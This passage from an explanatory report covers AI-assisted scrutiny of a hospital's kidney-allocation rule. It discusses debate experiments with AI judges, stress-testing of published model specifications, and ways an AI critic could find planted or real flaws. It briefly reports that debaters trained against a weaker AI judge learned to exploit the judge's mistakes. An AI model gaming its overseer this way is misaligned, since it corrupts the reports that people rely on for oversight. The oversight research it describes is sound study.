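The results for AI judges were less encouraging for proposals like Leike's, in which simulated panel members would do most of the judging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Rahman and colleagues had found that AI judges imitating particular people reached 78.5%, better than the human judges. Carro and colleagues also cite a study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved debaters' answers to mathematical questions, but the debaters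 also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but every method succeeded less often as that system became stronger.

The judges in both experiments answered factual questions whose answers the researchers could check. The evidence is therefore most relevant to the hospital's disputes about dates, survival and waiting times, and it supports using debate on questions of fairness only by analogy.

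### Searching published specifications for conflicts

AI systems have already searched a real specification for flaws, on a larger scale than any panel could. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. One request asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. Writing it could mislead the company.

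The researchers added versions in which the user leaned towards one value, and ended up with more than 300,000 varied scenarios. They gave these to twelve models from four companies and had another model rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly each answer favoured each value. The twelve models' answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of the scenarios.

Disagreement between models can point to unclear rules, because models trained on the same clear rules should behave alike. Zhang and colleagues had three AI models judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's Model Spec. All five models broke the rules in 9.7% of the scenarios on which they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. When every kind of answer breaks a rule, the rules may contradict each other. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also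 to avoid helping with harm, and for some requests, both helping and refusing break one of these rules.

Other scenarios exposed gaps in the Model Spec. In one, someone living in a dangerous place asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun at home, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The evaluators ruled that all the answers complied, so the Model Spec gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when a specification has such gaps, the people and training methods that apply it have to settle its conflicts themselves.

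The three evaluators agreed on 72% of answers on average. If each had flagged the same share of answers at random, they would have agreed on about 52%. Most of the disagreements the researchers examined arose because the evaluators interpreted the principles differently. For example, one thought a model could rewrite a Holocaust survivor's account in slang because the family owned it, while another thought refusing was the conscientious choice. Members of a panel could likewise approve the same wording without realizing that they interpret it differently.

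The method has limits as a way of judging a specification. Five models may all break a clear and consistent rule because training failed to teach it. AI models also wrote the scenarios, answered them and did most of the rating, so the search could miss conflicts that none of them detected. When it does find two principles in conflict, someone still has to decide which should take priority.

### The kidney rule in parts

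How much an AI assistant can help the panel depends on the kind of claim it is checking. The kidney page contains several kinds, and different evidence settles each.

| Part of the rule | Example question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do any two clauses contradict each other? | Computation |
| Factual premises | Do transplants add as many years as the page predicts? | Records and specialists |
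| Clear cases | Does the page ever favour the surgeon's namesake? | Verdicts that nearly everyone shares |
| Unclear cases | Who should win when a long wait competes with a large benefit? | Verdicts on which people waver |
| Weights | Is a year gained worth 1.75 years waited? | No agreed test |

AI assistance makes consistency very easy to check. Suppose the page also promises that nobody will lose points because of a disability. A program can search for two patients who differ only in a disability that shortens life expectancy, find that one has fewer points, and show the panel that its formula breaks this promise. The hospital could also use Zhang and colleagues' method and ask several AI models to apply the page to the same patients. If some models count "years already waited" from the first dialysis session and others from the listing date, their verdicts on Ms Adams will differ, and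 the panel will notice an ambiguity it might otherwise have missed.

The factual premises also become easier to check, because a critic can search thousands of old records and show the panel the few that matter. If the page predicted that patients over 60 would gain nine years but past patients gained six, the panel can compare the figures. Debate has its best experimental support for this kind of checking. The main danger is a long statistical argument with a mistake that nobody can locate, so the panel should prefer conclusions that several independent sets of records support.

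The panel's judgement is reliable enough to settle debates about clear cases, like the easy pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' study. An AI critic could search all 550 billion pairs for the verdicts most likely to appal the panel and present the worst 50. At ten minutes each, the panel could review these in a little over eight hours, compared with 50 hours for 300 random pairs.

When a critic finds no flaws in a page, that is good evidence the page is sound only if the critic usually finds flaws that exist. The hospital could test this by planting known flaws in other pages, as Leike's team did with programs. Suppose the panel thinks the page has an even chance of containing a serious flaw, and the critic finds 90% of planted flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the critic then finds nothing, the chance of a serious flaw falls to about 9%. Leike warned that it is hard to make planted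 flaws natural, so the critic may miss more real flaws than the test suggests, and the true chance could be higher. It could be much higher if the critic and the proposer came from the same developer and tended to miss the same flaws.

Debate helps less with unclear cases, because when a debate comes down to a pair of patients that people waver over, the verdict is unreliable. But a program can combine many unclear cases into a clearer one. If each of 1,000 such pairs includes one disabled patient, and following the page would mean deciding against that patient in 900 of them, the panel can see a bias that no single pair would show.

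An AI assistant can show the panel what a weight implies. Suppose one patient would gain ten years and has waited one, and another would gain five years and has waited nine. At 1.75 points per year gained, the first patient ranks higher, with 18.5 points to 17.75. At 1.5 points, the second ranks higher, with 16.5 to 16. The order switches at 1.6. The assistant could find the pairs whose order changes as the weight moves from 1.5 to 2, and estimate how many people would die waiting under each weight. The panel could then compare patients it can picture instead of decimals, but it would still have to decide which patient should get the kidney.
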